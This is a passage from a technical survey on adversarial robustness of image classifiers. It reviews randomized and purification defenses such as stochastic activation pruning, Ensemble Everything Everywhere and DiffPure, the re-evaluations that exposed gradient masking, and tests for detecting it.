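Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. Their argument came from game theory. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as in rock paper scissors, the best strategy is often to choose at random. An ideal defense may therefore have to be random, but a particular random defense can still leave every adversarial example in place.

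Their method prunes each layer's activations. If an activation makes up a share p of the layer's total (ignoring signs), the program keeps it with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^r

where r is the number of random draws for that layer. It sets the pruned activations to zero and divides the others by q, which keeps their average value unchanged. With r = 100, an activation with 1% of the total has a 63% chance of surviving and grows by a factor of 1.6 if it does. One with 0.1% survives less than 10% of the time and grows by a factor of about 10. The network mostly keeps its large activations, so the method works on finished networks without retraining.

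Dhillon and colleagues already averaged gradients over random draws when they attacked their own defense, mostly with FGSM. The 2018 auditors criticized them for taking only a single step, but the defense paper also includes an iterative attack. The auditors averaged ten draws at every step of PGD and also had to keep the gradient from exploding when the program divided by a very small q. They reported 9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

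Both figures are for a faulty copy of the defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the original method averages the network's output over several passes, a step Carlini left out when he rebuilt it for the audit. To restore normal accuracy on clean images, he doubled r, which prunes less and weakens the defense. The audit's attack mostly failed against a correct version that averaged 100 passes. At 0.031, the attack produced the attacker's target class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

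Adversarial examples computed on the unpruned network succeeded more often, 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore turned to BPDA, the method that had defeated thermometer encoding. They pruned in the forward pass but not in the backward pass, so the gradient came from the unpruned network. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The audit's conclusion that the defense does not work was correct, but its evidence was wrong, and averaging the defense's own gradients was not enough to break it.

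### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined randomness with two kinds of ensembling, which merges several predictions into one. They wanted a classifier that processes images more as people do. Human eyes make tiny involuntary movements and see most of a scene at low resolution, so the brain never has to judge an object from one sharp, still image.

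The defense imitates this by turning a 32-by-32 image into four versions, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, and enlarging them all to the same size. It shifts each version by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and color, and adds random noise several times as large as the attacker's budget of 8/255. The network receives all four versions at once, stacked as 12 color channels instead of the usual three.

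The defense also takes predictions from layers throughout the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the final prediction. The classifiers on the last layers then predicted the attacker's class, but those on most earlier layers still predicted the correct one. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly affected only nearby layers. But each attack targeted only one layer, so these results don't show how hard it would be to fool many layers together.

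CrossMax, the voting rule that merges the predictions, works as follows:

1. For each predictor, subtract its highest logit from all its logits. Its favorite class now has a score of 0 and the others are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives it.
3. For each class, take the median score, or the second- or third-highest when the predictors are layers of one network. The class with the largest result wins.

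Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" the logits (6, 2), (5, 3) and (0, 40), where an attacker has completely fooled the third. Averaging the logits gives 3.7 for cat and 15 for dog, so the fooled predictor determines the result. Under CrossMax, step 1 gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−40, 0), and step 2 changes nothing. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the ensemble correctly answers "cat", and the attacker would have to fool two of the three predictors to change the answer.

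The same rule makes the gradient less informative. In this example, dog's score of −2 comes entirely from the second predictor, and cat's score of 0 does not respond to small changes. The gradient therefore shows only how to fool the second predictor. After a few steps, another predictor may supply the median, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this constant switching as an advantage because the attacker has to keep adjusting to it.

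### Why the defense was persuasive

The results were remarkable for a defense without adversarial training. The best version used three separately trained networks, each of which combined its layers' predictions by voting. On CIFAR-10, it had 90.20% clean accuracy and 71.88% robust accuracy under the version of AutoAttack designed for randomized models, close to RobustBench's highest figure at the time, 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 48.16%, compared with the previous record of 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100, but this training used FGSM, which can itself cause gradient masking.

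Attacks on the defense also produced changes that looked meaningful, whereas an ordinary network's adversarial changes resemble noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255, an attack from "pear" to "apple" added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. They also generated recognizable pictures of all 100 classes, starting from a plain gray square. They offered these pictures as support for their proposal that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will usually be robust.

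The final CIFAR-10 test used only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The reported accuracies were also higher than those recorded while the attacks ran. For a single CIFAR-100 network with voting among layers, the reported accuracy was 46.29%, but it had been 34.77% after one of the two attacks and 30.08% after the other. The reported figure seems to come from running the attacked images through the network again with new random draws. If so, many of the adversarial examples had fooled the network on one draw and failed on the next, as we would expect from an attack that averages over too few draws.

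To check for gradient masking, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average. They argued that robust accuracy would have collapsed if the voting rule had been masking the gradient. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. Both versions kept the random input and CrossMax's two subtraction steps, so the comparison could not rule out masking from those parts.

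### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found severe masking, which they attribute to both the randomness and the voting rule. (This is not the Zhang who introduced TRADES.) They plotted the loss around individual images, moving each image in two directions and showing the loss as height. On a network with useful gradients, this surface has a fairly smooth slope that PGD can climb. The defended network's surface was jagged, so the slope at one point poorly predicted the loss a short distance away.

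They also tested whether the original evaluation could find adversarial examples known to exist. In this kind of unit test, the evaluator changes only the last stage of the classifier, so that at least one input within the budget is certain to get a different answer, and then runs the attack on the altered classifier. A good attack should find such an input nearly every time. If it doesn't, its failures on the real classifier are weak evidence of robustness.

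The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. If natural adversarial examples were as hard to find as the planted ones, a completely vulnerable network would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 40% under this attack. But the two kinds may not be equally hard to find, so the test can't be used to correct the reported robust accuracy. Running the test doesn't require knowing how to break the defense, so the designers could have run it before publishing.

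Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues then built an attack in stages. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, from the revised version of their paper (February 2025).

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD | 54.0 |
| With transferred adversarial examples | 32.6 |
| With averaging over random draws (EOT) | 27.5 |
| With further changes | 11.3 |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.8% under the full attack.

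Plain PGD did more damage than AutoAttack, although AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD. The largest drop, more than 21 points, came from adding transferred examples, and averaging over draws lowered accuracy by only about five more points. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the stages, but the pattern suggests randomness was not the main obstacle. Averaging removes noise from the gradient but doesn't help when the average gradient is itself misleading, as it can be under a voting rule that switches between predictors. Stochastic activation pruning was similar, since the attack that finally broke it took its gradients from the undefended network.

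### An error in the attack, and Fort's reply

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported robust accuracies near zero in the first version of their paper, from November 2024. Some of the image changes behind those figures were far too large. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes trying to reproduce the attack, getting inconsistent results, and finding the cause in the evaluators' code.

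The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every pixel within 8/255 of its value at the start of that round, but later rounds started from the image the previous round had already changed, so the total change could exceed the 8/255 budget. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, and one of the published attack's images had a change of about 83/255, more than ten times the budget. Comparing the final image with the original would have exposed the mistake.

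Fort reported the error in December 2024. Jie Zhang confirmed it by e-mail, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged it two days later. The revised paper corrects the attack and thanks Fort. Against the corrected attack, the defense kept 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100 instead of almost none, so the error accounted for only part of the attack's success.

Fort maintains that the defense has real, if limited, robustness. He points out that the evaluators attacked a simple demonstration version, and he ran his own properly bounded attack on a stronger version that uses all 54 layers from the original experiments. The stronger version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. That is well above what an ordinary network would keep, but less than half of the 48% originally claimed and far below the 42.67% of the best adversarially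 trained network at the time. Like any measured robust accuracy, it is only an upper bound.

He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images with a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect in a larger sample. It accounted for less than six percentage points of robust accuracy in that sample, so it would explain little of the drop from 61.8% to 11.3%.

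### What recognizable attack images prove

The re-evaluation also weakens the argument that interpretable gradients indicate robustness. This defense's gradients were badly masked, yet attacks on it produced recognizable images of apples and mountains. Those attacks took hundreds of steps and made changes many times larger than 8/255. Over that distance, an attack can follow the broad trend of the loss even if the loss is jagged at small scales. Robust accuracy depends on changes within 8/255, where the jaggedness hinders attacks most.

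Attacks on the defense may produce recognizable images because it has noise, shifts and several resolutions built in, whether or not the network is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves generated recognizable pictures from ordinary ImageNet classifiers and from CLIP, none of which had been made robust. A plain attack on CLIP gave a noise-like pattern. Buildings began to appear when they added random noise and small shifts during the attack, and the picture became clear when they also built the perturbation from several resolutions.

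The recognizable images from Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network are therefore only weak evidence against masking. The small effect of stronger attacks on such networks is better evidence.

### Randomized defenses in 2026

Researchers still propose randomized defenses, some of which still rely on averaging to slow attackers down. *MOAT* (2026) protects image classifiers against attacks that make them waste computation. It resizes images at random and rounds their values, and the paper argues that EOT would make an attack much slower. The 2018 audit had already rejected this kind of argument, on the grounds that a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

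*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor to defend against black-box attackers who see the model's scores. EOT works here too, since an attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. Square Attack combined with averaging reached success rates of almost 80% and 70% against earlier randomized defenses, while random scaling lowered the attacker's success rate by at least about 45%. But a positive factor leaves every prediction unchanged, just as inflating the logits does in distilled networks, so all the original network's adversarial examples still work.

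Other defenses try to make averaging over draws less useful. *DIGN* (2026) adds learned randomness to a finished network. It builds on DRIFT, an earlier method that trains random filters to have gradients that differ from each other. If the part of the gradient that all draws share shrinks by half while the rest stays the same, an attacker needs four times as many draws for an equally good estimate. The network is harder to attack if a change that fools one draw fails on most others. But if the gradients disagree only near the original image, there may still be a change within the budget that fools nearly all draws, and an attacker could look for it on a different model.

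*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes the highest recent claim, reporting 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under the randomized version of AutoAttack, with 86.81% clean accuracy. That would beat the leader on RobustBench. As evidence that the defense doesn't mask gradients, the paper points out that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was less effective and left accuracy at 81.81%. Masked gradients would often produce the opposite order, but randomness also hinders Square Attack, which decides which changes to keep by comparing scores that vary from draw to draw. The main PGD test averaged only five draws per step, and ten were not enough against stochastic activation pruning. Transferred examples helped most against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but the paper's transfer test uses examples from a separate ResNet-50. Examples from a network with the same weights and the random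 parts removed would be a harder test, as they were for stochastic activation pruning.

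## Purifying images with generative models

A purifier uses a generative model trained on clean images to replace each input with a similar but more natural-looking image, which the classifier then labels. The classifier therefore needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to anticipate a particular attack. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced the accuracy of one early purifier from a claimed 46% to 9% but left another at 55%. DiffPure (2022) at first appeared to have about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attacks using more accurate gradients lowered this to below 50%, but nobody has brought it close to zero within the usual perturbation budget.

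### Gradients through long computations

Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Purification assumes that an attack pushes an image slightly outside this set and that moving it back removes the harmful change. Most purifiers move the image back in many small steps, each starting from the output of the previous one, and a white-box attacker has to differentiate through all of them.

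Because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of the steps, small effects compound. Over 100 steps, a small change that shrinks by 10% at each step ends at 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step ends at about 14,000 times its original size. A very small derivative can be correct, since a purifier that removes small changes should have one, but it masks the weakness when other changes within the budget still get past the purifier. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every step, and 100 passes through a large network usually produce more of them than a graphics processor can hold in memory.

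Repeated JPEG compression shows that a long chain of processing steps can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compressed ImageNet photographs 50 times in a row before classifying them, and used a smooth version of JPEG to compute gradients. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under a PGD attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds was 67.92%, barely below the 69.92% on clean images. When the attack differentiated through only one round, the same defense's accuracy was 7.10%. A defense with a single round of compression had 5.50% accuracy, so the other 49 rounds added almost no protection.

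### PixelDefend

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. It replaces each pixel with the most probable value within a fixed distance of its input value. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a maximum perturbation of 0.031, with a classifier that had no adversarial training. They dismissed attacks on the complete system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to calculate them.

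The auditors avoided this computation by using BPDA, with the identity function replacing the purifier in the backward pass. This is a reasonable approximation because the purifier is allowed to change each pixel only slightly. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. When the auditors also left the purifier out of the forward pass, the attack failed completely, so PixelDefend removed changes designed for the bare classifier but not those designed to survive purification. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than it was alone.

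### Defense-GAN and its imperfect search

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, restricted the classifier's input further. They trained a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. To classify an image x, the program looks for

z* = the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. It searches by gradient descent from several random starting points and keeps the best result. The classifier therefore never receives the attacker's image, only the generator's closest imitation of it. Samangouei and colleagues expected the search loop to make white-box attacks difficult.

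The defense's own evaluation used a white-box attack that differentiated through the purification loop. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, this attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest, even though it could change the images by any amount. An attacker with no limit can turn a 3 into a 7, so a working attack should have succeeded every time. The low error rates are clear evidence that the gradients were masked.

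The auditors first tried a change of variables, also called reparameterization. The attacker stops searching over pixels and searches over z, looking for an image that resembles x but gets the wrong label:

min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

Here L is a loss that is small when the classifier is wrong, and c sets its weight. Each step differentiates through the generator once and never through the purifier's loop. The search found an adversarial example for every digit, and the average change was only 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool the undefended classifier. The generator can produce all these examples, so each one is already its own closest imitation and a perfect purifier would return it unchanged. The ideal version of Defense-GAN would therefore have 0% robust accuracy.

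The real purifier is imperfect because its gradient descent stops after a fixed number of steps and usually ends at a different z. This gives a slightly different digit that the classifier often labels correctly, so the attack failed against the actual defense. The auditors then used BPDA with the identity function, as they had with PixelDefend, which left 55% accuracy. The largest successful changes were about 2.7 times the average change that fools the undefended classifier.

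Defense-GAN complicates the argument against masking, because the auditors found masked gradients but could not break the defense completely. Its remaining protection seems to come from errors in the search, which disturb the attacker's image much as random noise would. If so, a better search would weaken the defense. The 55% is also only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. The identity is a poorer approximation here than for PixelDefend, because nothing keeps the generator's imitation within a fixed distance of the input. The result also gives little evidence of how the defense would perform on photographs, because Defense-GAN was not accurate enough on CIFAR-10 to test there.

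### DiffPure: adding noise, then removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier, DiffPure, from a diffusion model, the kind of generator that also supplied extra images for adversarial training. DiffPure starts from a noisy copy of the input instead of pure noise:

1. Scale the image down slightly and add Gaussian noise ε: x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.
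2. Remove the noise in many small steps, 100 for CIFAR-10. At each step, the diffusion model estimates which way to move the pixels to make the noisy image more probable, and the program also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0 to 1 scale, more than five times the attack budget of 8/255. This noise overwhelms the attacker's change but leaves the object's shape visible, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the theorem does not establish how close they are at this noise level. Adding more noise eventually erases the object too.

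On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a reported clean accuracy of 89.02% on the whole test set and a robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255 on 512 of its images. The best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. DiffPure also did well against attacks that bend the image or limit its total change, against which networks trained with a per-pixel limit do poorly.

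These figures came from AutoAttack with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores none of the intermediate images. It reconstructs them by solving the denoising equation in reverse, together with a second equation for the gradient. The method is exact in theory, but in practice every reconstructed image contains numerical error.

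In one of their own experiments, removing the noise with a deterministic method raised clean accuracy slightly to 90.79% but lowered robust accuracy to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness makes the defense stronger, but it could also have made the attack weaker, which gives some reason for caution.

### Re-measuring DiffPure

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to create an adversarial image, then tests it on the full defense. Under PGD, robust accuracy fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

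SODEF, a smaller defense, allowed a direct check of the adjoint method because exact backpropagation through it was possible. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with exact ones. The classifier without SODEF had 53.69%, so what looked like a small gain from the defense was a loss.

BPDA was a poor substitute this time, leaving DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to BPDA's identity approximation. The approximation suits JPEG and simple filters, which barely change an image, but a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even clean images. With the same surrogate gradients, AutoAttack was also weaker than plain PGD with averaging, leaving accuracy at 63.60%.

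Later studies used checkpointing to get exact gradients. This method saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when the backward pass needs it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the existing implementations and found faults in all of them. In one, the forward and backward passes rounded the time of each denoising step differently. The resulting error grew over the 100 steps until, on a test image, it was as large as the gradient itself.

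Earlier attack code also ignored the effect of guidance, which some purifiers use to keep pulling the image back toward the original input during denoising. Guidance gives the input a second route to influence the result. In MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise, it is the only route, so the attack had no meaningful gradient. Its designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy was 25.78% even when the defense took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

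Kassis and colleagues also changed how they scored the attacks. Wang, Fu and colleagues had pointed out in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing one random purification understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same image again. The table gives the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and test images vary between results, so differences of a few points mean little.

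| Study | Gradients and attack | An image counts as correct if | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint, AutoAttack | One purification is right | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate, AutoAttack | One purification is right | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate, PGD | One purification is right | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack, 10 steps | One purification is right | 48.05 |
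| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack, 100 steps | The majority of 10 are right | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, AutoAttack, 100 steps | All 10 are right | 17.19 |

The last row counts an attacked image as correct only if all ten purifications are classified correctly, which is stricter than ordinary robust accuracy. If the defense classifies an attacked image correctly 80% of the time, a majority of ten independent purifications will be right about 97% of the time, but all ten will be right only 11% of the time. The stricter score suits a spam filter, where a sender can keep trying and needs to get through only once. The majority vote is fairer for comparing DiffPure with other classifiers.

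Correct gradients mattered under the strict score too. With a standard full-gradient attack, the implementation in *DiffHammer* had left accuracy at 36.91%, more than twice the figure that Kassis and colleagues obtained. But for a single purification, the exact gradients used by Kassis and colleagues gave about the same result as the 2023 surrogate. *ADBM* (2024), which also found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, measured 42.16% for a version with five denoising steps and the usual amount of noise. The original figure of 70.64% was therefore far too high, but estimates of single-purification accuracy have since stayed in the forties.

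Kassis and colleagues conclude that diffusion purification is not a viable defense. They prove that averaged gradients steer the purifier's diffusion model toward images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem explains why the attack makes progress, but it doesn't establish how far the attack can get within a budget. In their experiment, the attack stopped at 39.45%.

Their low-frequency attack brought accuracy closer to zero under a different budget. It alters neighboring pixels together, which makes the change harder to wash out with noise. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, it caps a computed measure of how different two images look to people. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, despite majority voting. An adversarially trained classifier did no better in this setting, at 0.78%, so the result shows a weakness shared by both families of defense.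 It is not evidence that DiffPure's robustness at 8/255 was an illusion.

### Testing compression for masking

Some purifiers use learned image compression instead of a diffusion model. One network encodes the image in fewer numbers, and another reconstructs it. The reconstruction can be blurry, or the second network can generate realistic texture to replace lost detail. These purifiers are fast enough to test thoroughly. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues placed several of them in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked them with up to 400 steps of PGD.

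The purifier Hyperprior seemed robust because its gradient was no more useful to an attacker than noise. Its accuracy was 79.20% on clean images and 78.92% under attack at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 79.22% when Räber and colleagues repeated the attack with random numbers in place of the purifier's gradient. It fell to 0.98% when they used the gradient of a separate network they had trained to imitate Hyperprior.

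They also varied the budget. Accuracy under the 400-step attack was as follows, with CRDR standing for a purifier whose realism the user can adjust:

| Budget | Hyperprior | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.20 | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 2/255 | 79.06 | 19.60 | 36.92 |
| 4/255 | 78.92 | 7.68 | 19.22 |
| 8/255 | 79.18 | 1.52 | 6.46 |
| 16/255 | 77.84 | 0.26 | 1.30 |

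Räber and colleagues reason that a larger budget lets the attack change the image more but does not repair a masked gradient. CRDR's accuracy collapses at 16/255, which therefore suggests that its gradients are not masked and that the accuracy left at 4/255 is real. At 4/255, the high-realism version kept about 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version, so its better clean accuracy does not fully explain its advantage under attack.

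The budget test is better at exposing masking than at ruling it out. Attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere also succeeded when they could make large changes, although its gradients were badly masked at small distances. CRDR's loss surface was about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's, and applying CRDR several times produced some further masking. Still, doubling the attack steps from 200 to 400 lowered the high-realism version's accuracy at 4/255 by less than one point, and at that budget attacks worked better with its true gradients than with those of an imitation network. The 19.22% probably includes some real robustness, though a better attack could lower it.

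CRDR did not add to the robustness that adversarial training provides. Räber and colleagues put it in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one, with and without an attack. At 4/255, the best classifier's accuracy dropped from 70.66% to 66.76%. They suggest that compression may remove details these classifiers rely on.

### The case for some real protection

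The best argument that diffusion purification does more than mask gradients comes from randomized smoothing. DiffPure starts by adding Gaussian noise, and every later step depends only on the noisy image. If the defense purifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions, Cohen and colleagues' guarantee applies even if the gradients are useless to an attacker. An ordinary classifier misclassifies images with this much noise, so the denoiser makes the copies clean enough to classify and gives the vote a clear winner.

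This guarantee covers only small changes. If the noise is 0.17 and 99% of the purified copies receive the correct label, the certified radius is about 0.17 × 2.33 = 0.40. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would be about 0.65, while a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 1.7. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge such certificates but set them aside because they require thousands of copies per image and cover only small changes.

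For perturbations beyond the certified radius, the evidence of robustness comes from failed attacks. With a majority vote over ten runs, DiffPure's accuracy under attack is 39.45%, well above the 0% of an ordinary network and a little below the 44.04% of the adversarially trained network from 2017. Its clean accuracy of 91.02% is higher than that network's 87.14%. But Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images, which gives a standard error of about three points, and DiffPure has to run its long denoising process ten times per image.

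Work from 2026 has improved both attacks and purifiers, but the new purifiers are not always tested against the stronger attacks. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gives another way to compute exact gradients within limited memory. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models and that PGD with averaging is more effective, but it tests its new purifier with a full-gradient AutoAttack to allow comparison with adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier remains substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack, which reduced a DiffPure variant to 0.0%. Its transfer test used examples computed against that variant.

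*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also tested simple purifiers on AI agents that read web pages as images, using 60 pages from a web shop. Against an attacker who did not know the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker used BPDA and averaged over two noise draws per step, these figures fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. More elaborate purifiers estimated from each page where to add noise, or how much, but gained nothing from these estimates. Their robustness depended on the overall noise level, as expected from the randomized smoothing argument.

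## Why masking leaves the weakness in place, and how to detect it

A defense that masks its gradients makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, so it looks more robust in ordinary tests than it is. A few masked defenses, however, also gave real protection. Several simple tests can expose masking. None can rule it out, although papers from 2025 and 2026 still use them for that purpose.

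### The argument and its premises

The case against masking goes as follows:

1. A model is robust on an image if it correctly classifies every version of the image that the budget allows.
2. An attack tries only some of those versions. If it fails, one search has found nothing, and an adversarial example may still exist.
3. Masking weakens searches that follow the gradient. It does not in itself move the decision boundary, so the same adversarial examples stay within reach.
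4. Attackers can search in other ways, for instance with a different loss, a substitute model or random changes.
5. So if a defense owes its good result to masking, its measured robust accuracy is higher than its true robust accuracy, and an attacker who searches differently can exploit the gap.

The gap can be written as a sum:

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + missed share

The missed share is the proportion of test images for which an attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists within the budget. Adversarial training is meant to raise the true robust accuracy, while masking raises the missed share, and an evaluator who runs one attack measures only the sum of the two. For the CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose large logits masked its gradients, cross-entropy PGD had a missed share of at least 39 percentage points.

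A failed attack proves little because of how robustness is defined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since an attacker needs only one way past the defense. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a "negative goal."

Multiplying a network's logits by 1000, or reporting only its top class, masks the gradients but leaves the decision boundary exactly where it was. Defenses that retrain the network or alter the image usually move the boundary too, so an evaluation has to determine how much of their apparent gain comes from masking.

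The claim that attackers can find another way to search is empirical. The record so far supports it well but doesn't guarantee it for the next defense. The 2018 audit completely circumvented six of the seven defenses in which it found obfuscated gradients. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, though not all of them relied on masking.

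### Cost, secrecy and partial protection

Masking might still be useful if it forces attackers to make many queries. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), which describes a defense for a malware classifier, supports this argument with query counts. Square Attack used 2,847 queries on average and succeeded 24.3% of the time. HopSkipJump, which sees only the predicted labels, used 1,923 and succeeded 18.7% of the time. A service that limited each customer to a few hundred queries might stop both.

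Carlini and colleagues consider black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries ordinary, and they see few realistic situations in which a white-box attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Query limits also do little against a substitute model. The attack on Amazon's service needed 800 queries to train the substitute, and after that each adversarial example needed only one. If a defense does force attackers to use more queries or computation, its designers can report how much, for example as the number of queries at which half the attacks succeed. This measure differs from robust accuracy, and it becomes outdated whenever someone writes a more efficient attack.

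A related argument for masking relies on keeping the model's weights secret. Most gradient attacks need the weights, and an attacker without them has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes disrupting that estimate by altering the probabilities the model returns. It tests this method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against four attacks that rely on those probabilities. Disrupting the estimate is a reasonable goal for a service that can keep its weights secret, but the adversarial examples remain available to anyone who obtains the weights or trains a good substitute model on the labels the service returns.

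Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. A network's weights are also a poor secret, because replacing them means training a new network, and adversarial examples for the old one often transfer to the new one. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions, but an attacker who knows their distribution can average over them.

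Masking and real protection can occur together, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Defense-GAN and one of the ballot classifiers with vanishing gradients both kept much of their accuracy under better attacks. Evidence of masking therefore shows that a measurement is unreliable, but it does not show that the true robust accuracy is zero, so the evaluator has to get around the mask and measure again.

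### The standing of adversarial training

Failed attacks don't prove that an adversarially trained network is robust either. Nobody has proved that the leading CIFAR-10 networks are robust to perturbations of size 8/255. Their measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it, as happened with defenses that were later broken.

The evidence for adversarial training is stronger than the evidence for defenses that mask gradients. Attacks on adversarially trained networks mostly behave as they should when gradients are informative, and researchers have been trying to break the method since 2017. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network by less than two percentage points. For small digit classifiers, formal verification has confirmed the robustness directly. A large hidden weakness is therefore unlikely, but a better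 attack could still lower the measured robust accuracy.

Few defenses have been re-evaluated. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one re-evaluated earlier defenses. A defense may therefore be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it.

A proof of robustness would be better than any number of failed attacks, and Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for one where possible. But such a proof, called a certificate, covers only specific images and doesn't guarantee robustness on the next image the model receives. Certificates also depend on correct software, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

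### Four warning signs

The 2018 auditors listed four test results that suggest masking. Each differs from what a properly working attack should produce, which means that the attack has missed adversarial examples.

One sign of gradient masking is that a single-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can reach any image that FGSM can reach, and many others, so it should fool the network at least as often. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck at a point where no small step appears to help. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. If the loss doesn't move mostly in the attacker's favor, a smaller step size may help.

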